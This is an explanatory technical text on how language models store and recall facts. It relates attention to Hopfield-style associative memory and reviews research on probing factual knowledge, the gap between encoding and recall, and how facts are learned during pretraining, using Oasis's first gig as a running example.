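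Training by gradient descent also adds up outer products. Each position in a training example changes a weight matrix by an outer product of the matrix's input at that position and an error signal from later layers. After many examples, the matrix is its starting value plus a long sum of these products. This sum has the same form as the linear memory, with error signals in place of the values. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Bietti and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on artificial data and found associations of this kind in the output matrix of an attention layer.

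### Attention as retrieval from the prompt

Interference is severe in the classical network partly because even weak matches contribute in proportion to their similarity. Modern Hopfield networks, also called dense associative memories, give strong matches disproportionately more influence. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield did this in 2016 by raising each pattern's match with the current state to a power n in the energy function, which makes capacity grow as the number of neurons to the power n − 1. Replacing the power with an exponential function makes capacity grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

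Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential version to patterns of ordinary real numbers, with the update

new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ × old state)

The columns of X are the stored patterns, and β is a positive number that controls how strongly the best match dominates. The update takes the dot product of the current state with every stored pattern, applies softmax to get weights, and returns the weighted average of the patterns.

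With the damaged pattern (0, 1, −1, −1) from before, the dot products are 3 for A and −1 for B. If β is 1, softmax turns these into weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and the new state is (1, 0.96, −0.96, −1). One update restores the missing first entry, and B's small weight changes the middle two entries only slightly.

This is nearly the calculation in an attention head, and it takes three changes to match it exactly. First, keys take the place of the stored patterns, and a query takes the place of the state. Second, β is set to 1/√d, where d is the length of the keys. Third, the head averages values instead of keys:

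output = V softmax(Kᵀq / √d)

Here q is the query, and the columns of K and V are the keys and values of the tokens the head can attend to.

The third change turns an autoassociative memory into a heteroassociative one. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) illustrates how the stored patterns in a dense associative memory serve as both keys and values, so the output is a cleaner version of the input. In the derivation by Ramsauer and colleagues, each value is still a transformed key. An ordinary transformer instead computes values from the token vectors with a separate matrix, so a head can match on one property of a token and return another.

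They also proved that the number of random patterns this kind of memory can store grows exponentially with d. The proof gives a minimum, which can be small at realistic sizes. In one of their examples, with 75 dimensions and a failure probability of 0.001, the formula guarantees about 11 patterns, though the actual capacity may be much higher.

*Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks* (2024) compares attention with a Hopfield network and notes that the patterns stored in an attention head come from the tokens of the current text. A pasted article about the Boardwalk gig becomes part of this memory, but only for that conversation. Training sets only the matrices that determine which tokens match and what the head returns.

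Without such an article, the answer has to come from the weights, for example from an MLP layer, where training fixes the keys and values. Jia and colleagues describe the parameters as long-term memory and the stored keys and values of the current text as short-term memory. The theory of attention as Hopfield retrieval describes short-term memory, so it doesn't by itself explain how a model recalls a fact from training.

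### Hidden-token training as memory formation

In separate work, researchers have studied whether training a network to predict hidden parts of a text or pattern makes it store its training examples. This work starts from pseudo-likelihood, the loss for predicting one hidden unit at a time. In *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings*, D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues (2025) applied it to a simple network in which each neuron is 1 or −1, and the probability of each state depends on a weighted sum of the other neurons. If each neuron always takes its most probable state, the prediction rule is Hopfield's update.

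The training rule also begins as Hebb's rule. Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, write the gradient in a form that makes this visible:

change in wᵢⱼ ∝ average over examples of xᵢ xⱼ (1 − tanh mᵢ)

The margin mᵢ is the correct state of neuron i multiplied by its weighted sum. It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the prediction is more secure. When all the weights are zero, every margin is zero and the factor in brackets is 1, leaving only Hebb's products. One step of gradient descent on A and B from zero weights therefore produces the weights in the table above, up to an overall scale.

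Training then moves away from Hebb's rule. Once a margin reaches 2, the factor is only about 0.04, so further weight changes come mainly from the entries with the smallest margins. These changes widen those margins, and wide margins create basins of attraction because changing a few of the other neurons is no longer enough to flip the sign of the sum.

D'Amico and colleagues tested this with random patterns in networks of 1,000 neurons. At 0.4 patterns per neuron, nearly three times the classical limit, the training examples still had large basins. The basins shrank rapidly towards zero above one pattern per neuron. The weights were not symmetric, so the network had no overall energy function, but the basins were at least as large as with symmetric weights.

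They then trained the same kind of network on structured data, including black-and-white images of handwritten digits measuring 14 by 14 pixels. With few training images, those images were fixed points. With many more, they were no longer fixed points, but the network settled equally close to training images and unseen test images. The average overlap was about 0.85, so roughly 15 of the 196 pixels differed. Protein sequences gave weaker results. With a large training set, the network moved away from both training and test sequences until only 55% to 60% of positions matched. Its attractors had something in common with real proteins, but it couldn't retrieve a particular sequence.

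*Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, by Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), connects this kind of training to attention. In a Potts model, which comes from physics, each position in a sequence takes one of several values. In the generalized version, one table gives how strongly each pair of positions interacts, and another gives how well each pair of values fits together. The researchers generated 3,000 sequences from such a model, each with 20 positions and 20 possible values per position, then trained attention layers to predict the value at a masked position from the rest.

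Factored attention is a simplified layer in which the attention weights depend only on the positions and the vectors being averaged depend only on the tokens. Its output has the same form as the Potts model's formula for the token at one position given the tokens at the others, and its masked-token loss is exactly the pseudo-likelihood. In the experiments, a single factored layer reached the best possible loss and recovered the table of interactions between positions. One ordinary attention layer recovered the interactions only partly and didn't reach the best loss. Three ordinary layers came closer, but no single attention map corresponded to the interactions.

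Masked-token training in this experiment learned the rules that generated the sequences, which is different from storing the sequences. The result doesn't apply directly to ordinary text, because the attention weights in a factored layer are the same for every input. Such a layer could learn that the eighth word depends strongly on the first, which helps with "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club", but the rule would fail if the sentence began with "In 1991".

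Pham and colleagues applied the test to language models. They used diffusion models that corrupt text by replacing tokens with random ones instead of masks, so the model must decide which tokens to change. They trained three sizes of model on different fractions of a news dataset, corrupted some of the tokens in training texts and unseen texts, and measured how many the models restored.

After training on little data, a model restored its training texts almost perfectly but failed on unseen ones, often changing tokens that had been correct. With more data, recovery of training texts fell and recovery of unseen texts rose, until the two rates were the same. Larger models needed more data to reach that point. This is the same transition that D'Amico and colleagues found, but in transformers trained on real sentences. The mathematical derivation covers only the simple network. Average recovery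 rates also count "the" and "Boardwalk" equally, so they don't measure how many facts a model retained.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A classical associative memory repeats one update until nothing changes. A transformer makes a single pass through a series of blocks, each with its own weights, so its layers are not repeated updates of the same memory. Ramsauer and colleagues answer that their network usually needs only one update. That is true when the stored patterns are well separated, but otherwise the result can depend heavily on stopping early. In the example with A and B, an attention head with four-entry keys would set β to 1/√4, or 0.5. One update then gives (1, 0.76, −0.76, −1), which is still clearly closer to A. Repeating the update indefinitely pulls the second and third entries to zero, leaving (1, 0, 0, −1), the average of A and B, which is no closer to one than to the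 other.

Language models also generate text in repeated steps, but these steps differ from the updates in a classical associative memory. A next-token model adds tokens without revising earlier ones. A standard masked diffusion model stops when no masks are left, even if another pass would predict different tokens. The diffusion models that Pham and colleagues studied are more like a classical memory because they can change any token at each step.

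The classical theory also works best when stored patterns have little in common, but facts overlap heavily. Thousands of sentences mention Oasis, many other bands played at the Boardwalk, and "played their first gig at" fits almost any band. Tyulmankov notes that with Hebb's rule, correlated patterns can reduce capacity so severely that adding neurons no longer helps. Gradient descent works much better, since it can use the common structure instead of storing each pattern separately. In one test on patterns built from shared features, D'Amico and colleagues exceeded the theoretical limit for unrelated patterns, which is two per neuron.

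Attention can also blend similar items, because the modern Hopfield update can settle near the average of stored patterns that are close together. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over all the tokens, and heads in higher layers mostly average over some of them. Attention therefore averages over several items more often than it retrieves a single one.

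A classical memory succeeds when it returns something it stored, and any other stable state is an error, but a language model has to complete sentences that appear nowhere in its training text. Pham shows how recalling stored examples turns into producing new ones, using a small diffusion model trained on points from a circle. Two training points became two separate attractors. With nine, new attractors began to appear at points outside the training data, like the spurious patterns of a Hopfield network. With 1,000, the low-energy states joined into a continuous ring, and the model could produce any point on the circle.

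A model can work out the shape of a circle from enough of its points, but it can't work out where Oasis made their debut from where other bands made theirs. To recall the right venue, it needs an association learned from text about Oasis. A model that has learned only what sentences about debuts have in common will fill the gap with a plausible Manchester club, which may be the wrong one.

The analogy holds for retrieval by content, which can fail when similar keys interfere with each other. The training results also support a limited link between prediction and storage, because learning to fill gaps can turn a small set of examples into attractors. With a large and varied training set, the attractors no longer correspond to individual texts, so fixed points are a poor way to define what a language model has stored. Restoring a sentence is also weak evidence that the model has stored it,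 since models trained on enough data restore unseen sentences about as well as those they trained on.

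## What a correct completion shows about what a model knows

If a model completes "Oasis played their first gig at the" with "Boardwalk", we can conclude that it knows where the band made its debut only if the answer came from something it learned about Oasis, it took account of the whole sentence's meaning, and it could answer the same question worded differently. Researchers have tested all three conditions since 2019 and found many cases in which they fail.

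### LAMA and closed-book questions

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) define a model as knowing a fact if it can predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact, such as "Dante was born in ___". Their test, LAMA (short for "language model analysis"), turns subject-relation-object triples into sentences like this one, using one handwritten template for each relation. Its largest part, T-REx, contains 34,039 triples covering 41 relations. Every object is a single token, and the model ranks about 21,000 candidate tokens for each blank.

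The strongest model they tested, BERT-large, has 340 million parameters. On T-REx it ranked the right object first 32.3% of the time and in the top ten about 60% of the time. The researchers compared it with a conventional knowledge base, which they built by running extraction software over Wikipedia sentences that state the same facts. The knowledge base scored 33.8%, even with generous help in matching names. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, but the model had no access to that text during the test. BERT's scores ranged from 74.5% for one-to-one relations such as "capital of" to 1.4% for dates of birth, which come from another part of LAMA.

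In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), Roberts and colleagues instead fine-tuned T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters to answer ordinary questions without any documents, which they called closed-book question answering. Most earlier systems had received an article containing the answer or searched for one. *Knowledge Prompts* (2022) reports that the 11-billion-parameter model scored 51.0% and 60.5% on two sets of questions from the quiz collection TriviaQA, while the much smaller T5-Large scored 28.3% and 32.0%. The larger model had also had extra training that focused on predicting named entities in Wikipedia text, so size doesn't explain the whole difference.

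### Guessing from names and templates

A model can complete a LAMA sentence correctly without having learned the fact. Some relations have a few very common objects, so giving the same answer for every subject will sometimes be right. Petroni and colleagues calculated that this strategy could score at most 22.0% on T-REx, about two thirds of BERT-large's score. The calculation uses answer frequencies from the test itself, which BERT didn't have, so it doesn't show that two thirds of BERT's correct answers were guesses.

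The comparison is more informative for some kinds of relation than for others. When a subject can have several correct objects, the fixed-answer strategy scores 22.0% and BERT-large scores 24.3%, so BERT-large's score is little evidence of knowledge about individual subjects. For one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital, the strategy scores only 1.8% and BERT-large scores 74.5%. BERT-large could hardly have done so well on capitals without associating particular cities with particular countries.

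The subject's name can also give the answer away. LAMA includes "London Jazz Festival is located in ___", which BERT-large got right, and "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", which it got wrong. Other names give weaker hints. For the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT's top five answers were Rome, Florence (the correct answer), Naples, Milan and Bologna, with the first two practically tied. If Florence had scored slightly higher than Rome, LAMA would have counted the fact as known, although BERT may have recognized only that the name sounds Italian. According to *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), Poerner and colleagues removed easily guessed examples from LAMA to address this problem. *CoLAKE* (2020) calls the harder version LAMA-UHN and describes it as the more factual part of the test.

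### Negation and misleading words

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which subjects and objects appear together without understanding the sentences that connect them. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested this by adding words such as "not" to LAMA's sentences. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On T-REx relations with one correct object per subject, its first choice stayed the same after negation for 45.0% of the sentences. A negated sentence often has no single right completion, and a model can't decline to answer in LAMA, but repeating the object that made the original sentence true is usually wrong.

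They also found that changing the subject, such as replacing Einstein with Newton in a sentence about a birthplace, generally changed BERT's ranking of the candidates more than adding "not" did. BERT's answers therefore depended on the subject. This is what one would expect from an associative memory in which the subject retrieves its object regardless of what the rest of the sentence says about the two.

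Ordinary text contains few negated sentences, so Kassner and Schütze trained a smaller BERT from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The text used adjectives to describe 200 invented subjects, as in "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 30% of the subjects, training included only the positive sentences or only the negative ones, and the model was tested on the missing kind. It completed about 90% of its training sentences correctly but only about 20% of the test sentences. After fine-tuning to classify sentences as true or false, it got every test sentence right. Training on hidden words had taught it the individual sentences but not that "good" implies "not bad".

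Kassner and Schütze then put a misleading word in front of the unchanged sentence. BERT-large correctly completed a sentence about the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine with "Moscow", but with "Kiev?" in front it gave almost all its probability to Kiev. They tested only sentences that BERT had originally completed correctly. When the misleading word was one of BERT's high-ranked wrong answers, accuracy on the same group of T-REx relations fell by 59.9 percentage points. Putting twenty neutral sentences between the misleading word and the test sentence reduced the drop to 41.2 points. A random word caused a drop of 22.1 points.

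Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models were closer to matching shallow patterns than to recalling facts. That conclusion seems too strong for the results with misleading words, because a model needs some association with Moscow to give the right answer without the misleading word. The experiment shows that the association can be weak enough for one word to override it. The models date from 2018 and 2019, so their failures don't show that current models have the same weakness.

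### One wording and many

LAMA uses a single template per relation, so it can also miss facts that a model would produce with different wording. Petroni and colleagues found that some relations had better templates for a given model than the one they used, and argued that LAMA therefore measures a lower bound on what the model knows. But a template can also suit a model unusually well, and then a correct answer overstates how reliably the model can produce the fact.

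Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote 328 paraphrased templates for 38 relations, a collection called ParaRel. A consistent model gives the same answer to every paraphrase. All the models they tested had poor consistency, though it varied a lot between relations. As *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) explains, the test uses only relations with one correct object per subject, because otherwise two different answers could both be right. The test also restricts the model's answers to objects that occur in the data for that relation. A model can be consistent but wrong, for example if it always answers "the Haçienda" when asked where Oasis made their debut.

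### Encoded facts and known facts

A single score can't describe what a model has learned about a fact if the model answers correctly under one wording and wrongly under another. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one it probably met in training. It knows the fact if it can answer questions about it in different wordings and in both directions.

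One way to test whether a model encodes a fact is to give it the Wikipedia text that comes before the fact's object. For example, a text about Oasis introduces the band and ends just before the venue, with "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at". In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question placed after the same text, with neither task revealing the answer.

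To test knowledge, they remove the context and ask four questions. Two ask for the object: "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Where was Oasis's first show?" The other two, reverse questions, ask for the subject: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and "Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club?"

The model answers each question eight times, with some randomness, and another model grades the answers. The question's grade is

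g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

which leaves out partly correct answers and refusals. If E is the set of two tasks with context and Q is the set of four questions without it, then

encoded: ∃ q in E such that g(q) > 0.5

known: ∀ q in Q, g(q) > 0.5

The existential quantifier ∃ means "there is at least one", and the universal quantifier ∀ means "for every". One success is enough for encoding, because a model that can produce the fact in even one suitable context must have stored it somewhere. Knowledge requires success on all four questions, because it shouldn't depend on how someone asks.

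Suppose a model produces "the Boardwalk" in three of its eight continuations and six of its eight answers with context. Its grades are 0.375 and 0.75, so it counts as encoding the fact. If it answers four questions without context eight times each, and is correct seven, six, five and four times, it doesn't count as knowing the fact, because the last grade is 0.5 and the threshold requires more than 0.5.

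Calderon and colleagues use "thinking" to mean a chain of thought or any similar computation before the answer. They test encoding without thinking, because a model could use it to work out a fact it hadn't stored. They test knowledge both with and without thinking. They then use the results to place each fact in one of five profiles.

### Results from WikiProfile

The researchers built their benchmark, WikiProfile, from the opening sections of 10,000 sampled Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, picked out candidate objects, wrote the questions and used web searches to reject questions with more than one answer. If it rejected any question about a fact, the researchers dropped the whole fact. After a final check by hand, 2,150 facts remained, each with ten tasks: the two with context, the four without, and multiple-choice versions of those four. Thirteen models answered every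 question with and without thinking, giving about 4.5 million responses. To check the grading, the researchers had GPT-5 regrade 4,160 responses, and it agreed with Gemini's grades on 98.2% of them.

The table gives the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models. Gemma 3 is a family of Google models with public weights, and the two shown here have 1 billion and 27 billion parameters.

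| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 85.2 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 13.0 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 0.5 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 0.9 | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

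Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 had encoded 95.3% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98.1%. When answering without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 33.7% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 25.8%. Larger Gemma models had far fewer encoding failures, but recall failures rose from 13.0% of facts in the smallest model to 31.6% in the largest. The largest model had encoded many more facts, so there were more that it could fail to recall.

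Rare facts were harder to recall even when a model had encoded them. GPT-5 encoded 90.7% of the rare facts, which came from the least-viewed fifth of pages, and 98.4% of the popular facts, which came from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 52.9% of the rare ones and 77.8% of the popular ones without thinking.

Reverse questions were also harder for nearly all the models. GPT-5 passed both questions asking for the object for 83.0% of the facts it had encoded, and both asking for the subject for 74.0%. The difference disappeared in multiple choice, where GPT-5 picked the right option for 86.0% of encoded facts when the answer was the object and 90.7% when it was the subject. Nine of the thirteen models did better on the reverse questions in multiple choice, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. GPT-5 can therefore often pick out an answer,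 such as "Oasis", that it can't produce unaided, so its weights probably contain some link from the object back to the subject.

Some reverse questions contain extra hints. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so WikiProfile's version also names the director. Such hints may help a model rule out wrong options in multiple choice, which could explain part of the result.

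Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates on formal questions and more conversational versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This is compatible with ParaRel's results, because ParaRel measures whether a model gives the same answer about each fact when the wording changes. A model that answered half the facts correctly only in formal wording and the other half only in conversational wording would have equal success rates but be completely inconsistent.

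In models trained to use thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. For GPT-5 the figure was 64%, since 21.5% of all facts needed thinking and another 12.2% were encoded but could not be recalled even with it. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that models had not encoded. It helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. GPT-5's gap between forward and reverse questions shrank from 9 points to 2, and its gap between popular and rare facts shrank from 24.9 points to 14.5. Calderon and colleagues think that the text a model generates while thinking mainly helps it recall facts it has already stored.

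### How the definitions affect the gap

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a later summary of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) argue that future improvements in factual accuracy may come more from better use of what models have already encoded than from larger models and more data. How well the results support this depends partly on the two definitions, because passing one of two tasks is much easier than passing four of four.

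Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, with or without context, and each result was independent. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts, because encoding requires passing at least one of two tasks, but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%, because knowledge requires passing all four. This 33-point gap would appear even though the questions without context were no harder. If the chance were 80% for rare facts, encoding would fall by 3 points, to 96%, and knowledge by 25 points, to 41%. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the true effect must be smaller, but the different pass requirements probably explain some of the reported gap, including some of the larger gap for rare facts.

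GPT-5's results show how much the requirement to answer in both directions matters. Of the facts it had encoded, it passed all four questions for about 65%, both questions about the object for 83%, and both about the subject for 74%, so it failed in both directions for only about 8%. Most of GPT-5's recall failures without thinking are therefore facts it can retrieve reliably in one direction but not the other. Someone who asked only questions like where Oasis first played would count many of these facts as known.

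This problem doesn't affect the comparison between recall and multiple choice, because each format applies the same standard to both directions. It also doesn't affect the finding that thinking recovers a larger share of encoded facts than of unencoded ones, though a model with no stored answer may have less related knowledge to reason from.

### Does the context remind the model or help it guess?

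A model that completes the Wikipedia text about Oasis with "the Boardwalk" may be recalling a stored fact. But the text also mentions Manchester and 1991, which may be enough for a model that has learned the city's venues to guess the answer.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent guessing from context by having Gemini reject objects that were trivial or easy to guess. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14.3% of the facts, so for most of them the context alone isn't enough for a small model. Large models may still be guessing, because they know more about venues, people and dates. Strong models still encoded nearly all the facts at a threshold of 0.99, which requires every graded answer to be correct. This threshold excludes lucky guesses that vary between attempts, but not a plausible guess that the model makes every time. A stronger check would give models the same kind of context for facts that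 became public only after training, which they could only get right by guessing.

The tests can also miss stored facts. A model that fails both tasks might succeed with another context, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge when discussing facts that models produce only with thinking. "Not encoded" therefore means only that the model failed these two tasks.

The 95–98% figure applies only to facts from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. The researchers chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in training data, and they dropped facts that change over time or have several right answers. Models could encode a much smaller share of facts from local newspapers or specialist databases, and missing knowledge might still be the main problem for those facts.

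### Recognising an answer and producing it

Multiple-choice questions show that models can recognise answers they don't produce. *The Future of Facts* (2026) examines how this gap between generating and verifying facts develops. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre invented 150 facts, such as a cure for a fictional disease, so that no model could already know them. They then fine-tuned eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrased sentences per fact.

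Each model was tested during training on generation, which required naming the cure, and on verification, which required accepting the right cure and rejecting a wrong one. The two kinds of verification question counted equally, so a model that always answered yes would score 50%. In every model, verification improved before generation, and for a time a model could verify facts it almost never generated. This stage was not visible in the training loss.

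A single store of knowledge can explain the gap between verification and generation. To verify a fact, a model only has to choose between two answers, but to generate it, the model must rank the right name above every other name it could produce. An association too weak for generation may still be enough for verification. The difficulty of verification also depends on the wrong answer, since rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France is much easier than rejecting "London".

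When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, generation accuracy fell sharply, while verification accuracy declined gradually and levelled off higher. When they rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer, the models learned to produce it but still marked the old answer as correct. Similarly, a model that first learns that Tony McCarroll is the drummer of Oasis and is later trained only on text about his replacement might name the replacement but still mark "McCarroll is the drummer" as true. Recognizing an answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has the current fact, even if it shows that some trace of an answer remains.

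Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the oldest and most obscure events, the models could neither produce nor verify the answer. They could verify but not produce answers about events with better coverage, and could do both for events with the best coverage. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they inferred how often each fact appeared in it from the fact's topic and date.

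Other researchers, including Gekhman and colleagues in 2025, look for hidden knowledge in a model's internal vectors. They often train a small classifier, called a probe, to use these vectors to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the probe succeeds on questions the model answers wrongly, they may conclude that the model has encoded facts it fails to express. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the model might express the same facts in a more suitable context, so "hidden" would often mean hard to reach from a particular question. They also say it is still unclear how reliably internal methods show whether a model has encoded a fact. Scoring a proposed answer tests something closer to recognition than recall, and a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it writes an answer.

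## How facts enter the weights during training, and how many fit

During training, a model can begin to encode a fact without becoming able to recall it. Each time a training text mentions Oasis's debut, training changes the weights slightly. The change helps mainly in contexts that the model represents similarly, and later training on other texts gradually weakens it. Whether the model eventually can recall the fact depends on how often the fact appears, how much its wording varies, and what the model has already learned.

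### One update on the Oasis sentence

Suppose the model reads "Oasis played their first gig at the" and gives "Boardwalk" a probability of 0.10 and "Haçienda" 0.30, with the remaining 0.60 spread over thousands of other tokens. The training text continues with "Boardwalk". With the cross-entropy loss, the update pushes the right token's score up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, which is 0.90 for "Boardwalk". It pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability, which is 0.30 for "Haçienda".

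The easiest weights to follow are those of the unembedding matrix U, which turns the final vector h into scores. One step of gradient descent gives

change in U = η (t − p) hᵀ

where η is the learning rate (the size of the step), p lists the model's probabilities, and t has a 1 for the right token and 0 for all the others. This is an outer product like those in a linear associative memory, with h as the key. In another context, where the final vector is h′, the same update changes the scores by

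change in scores = η (t − p) (h · h′)

If h has length 1 and η is 1, which is far larger than in practice, this part of the update raises the probability of "Boardwalk" in the original context from 0.10 to 0.23. In a context that starts with the same probabilities but whose vector has a dot product of 0.5 with h, the probability rises to 0.15. If the context's vector is at right angles to h, this part of the update has no effect.

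If a question about where Oasis first played produces a vector similar to h, the update makes the right answer more likely. But if "The Stone Roses played their first gig at the" also produces a similar vector, the update could make a wrong answer more likely. Both the helpful transfer and the harmful interference come from the dot product h · h′. The model learns to separate the two bands only through further training on text about each.

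The update also changes earlier layers, because the error signal travels back through attention to the positions that contributed to the prediction. If a head at "the" gave a lot of weight to "Oasis", the MLP layers at "Oasis" receive a strong signal and can start adding information about the Boardwalk to the band's vector. Much of the signal goes to "gig" instead if the head mostly attended there. A real update averages the changes from a batch of texts, most of which have nothing to do with Oasis.

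### What remains after each exposure

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured these changes in OLMo, a model released with its training data and intermediate versions. They resumed training from several of these versions and inserted invented passages, such as one about a government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased each time. Others appeared only once. The researchers then tracked the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of each of 1,800 test sentences. Some test sentences repeated a sentence from a passage, some paraphrased one, and some required combining information from several sentences.

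The log probability of the right ending jumped within a few steps of each exposure and then fell until the next one. The jump was largest for repeated sentences and smallest for those that combined information. With paraphrased passages, the difference between repeated and reworded test sentences almost disappeared. Identical passages produced larger jumps than paraphrased ones on all three kinds of test sentence, but the gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps they were similar for both methods.

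Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. The share of the gain that the model lost between steps t₁ and t₂ after its peak was roughly

share lost = a log(t₂ / t₁)

so it lost as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For repeated sentences, in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 after identical passages and 0.21 after paraphrased ones. The advantage of paraphrasing was less consistent after 1.5 trillion tokens. The rates were then equal for reworded test sentences, and for those that combined information, the model forgot paraphrased passages slightly faster.

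Chang and colleagues suggest that this explains why models struggle with rare facts. If a fact reappears before the gain from its last appearance has faded, the gains accumulate until the model produces the right answer. If the interval between appearances is longer than a limit they call the learnability threshold, the model never learns the fact, however long training continues. They extrapolated this threshold from the fitted curves, and they expect it to vary between facts, for example with how many related facts the training text contains.

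The immediate gain was larger in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion, but it didn't grow significantly between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion training tokens. More training data therefore seems to help mainly by giving the model more encounters with more facts, and not by making it learn faster from each encounter. Reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 increased the immediate gain, but the model forgot so much faster that the estimated threshold, measured in tokens, was dozens of times shorter.

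### Why the wording has to vary

A model that gives a high probability to the right ending of a sentence may still fail to answer a question about the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, part 3.1, tested this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of whom had a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models with questions about the other half, whose biographies were in the training data but who weren't in any of the training questions.

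When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the model predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time, but it averaged only 9.7% on the test questions. More than half of that average came from birth dates, which always came right after the name. The model got 33% of the birth date questions right. A model with 682 million parameters trained for 1,350 passes still failed. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6%. Five differently worded biographies with the facts in a fixed order gave only 41%.

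To find out why, they trained probes to read each fact from the model's last layer at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to the preceding text as a whole, including the birth date and university. When it had trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could read nearly every fact as soon as the person's name had appeared.

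In associative memory terms, varied text changes the key. If every article about Oasis described the band's formation, then its members, then its first gig, the key for "Boardwalk" could include all of that text, which a short question doesn't contain. When the order and wording vary, only the band's name and the relation always come before the venue.

Varied text about some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Adding five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people raised accuracy for people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the fine-tuning questions were all about the new group. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. A real model may therefore learn to answer questions about an obscure band from one article, if it has been trained on many varied articles about famous bands in a similar style.

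Mixing questions into the original training also worked. When training included questions about half of the people from the start, the model scored 86.6% on questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. However, questions made up 80% of the training entries, far more than in ordinary text.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model with bidirectional attention and BERT's masking procedure. It learned birth dates and majors well but struggled with most other facts, even when the biographies varied. They attribute the difficulty to answers whose words predict each other. A visible "WA" helps the model restore "Bellevue", so the model can reduce its loss by linking the city to its state instead of to the person. At test time the whole answer is missing, so that link doesn't help. Month, day and year don't predict one another, so for birth dates the model had to use the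 name.

This weakness depends partly on the masking rate. When BERT's procedure selects one word of a two-word answer, it also selects the other only 15% of the time. In the masked diffusion loss, predictions made with both words hidden carry half the total weight. Masked diffusion models may therefore link multi-word answers to their subjects more reliably, but this experiment didn't test them.

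### The plateau before individual facts

To link a fact to a name, a new model must also learn to attend to the name. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process using a version of the same biographies and a next-token model with 44 million non-embedding parameters. They tested the model's recall of facts about each person with wordings it had not seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by reciting a training sentence.

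The model first learned how common each answer was overall. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the lowest level achievable using only these frequencies. It began to learn where each person was born only after this plateau. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people, so the model took longer to start learning individual facts when the population was larger.

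Zucchet and colleagues found that attention to the name increased during the plateau. To test whether this mattered, they saved one model's attention patterns at various stages of training and used them in place of a new model's own patterns as it trained. The new model had no plateau when it used patterns from after the first model's plateau. It learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with those of an untrained model, because the early patterns focused on words such as "born in" and gave little weight to the name.

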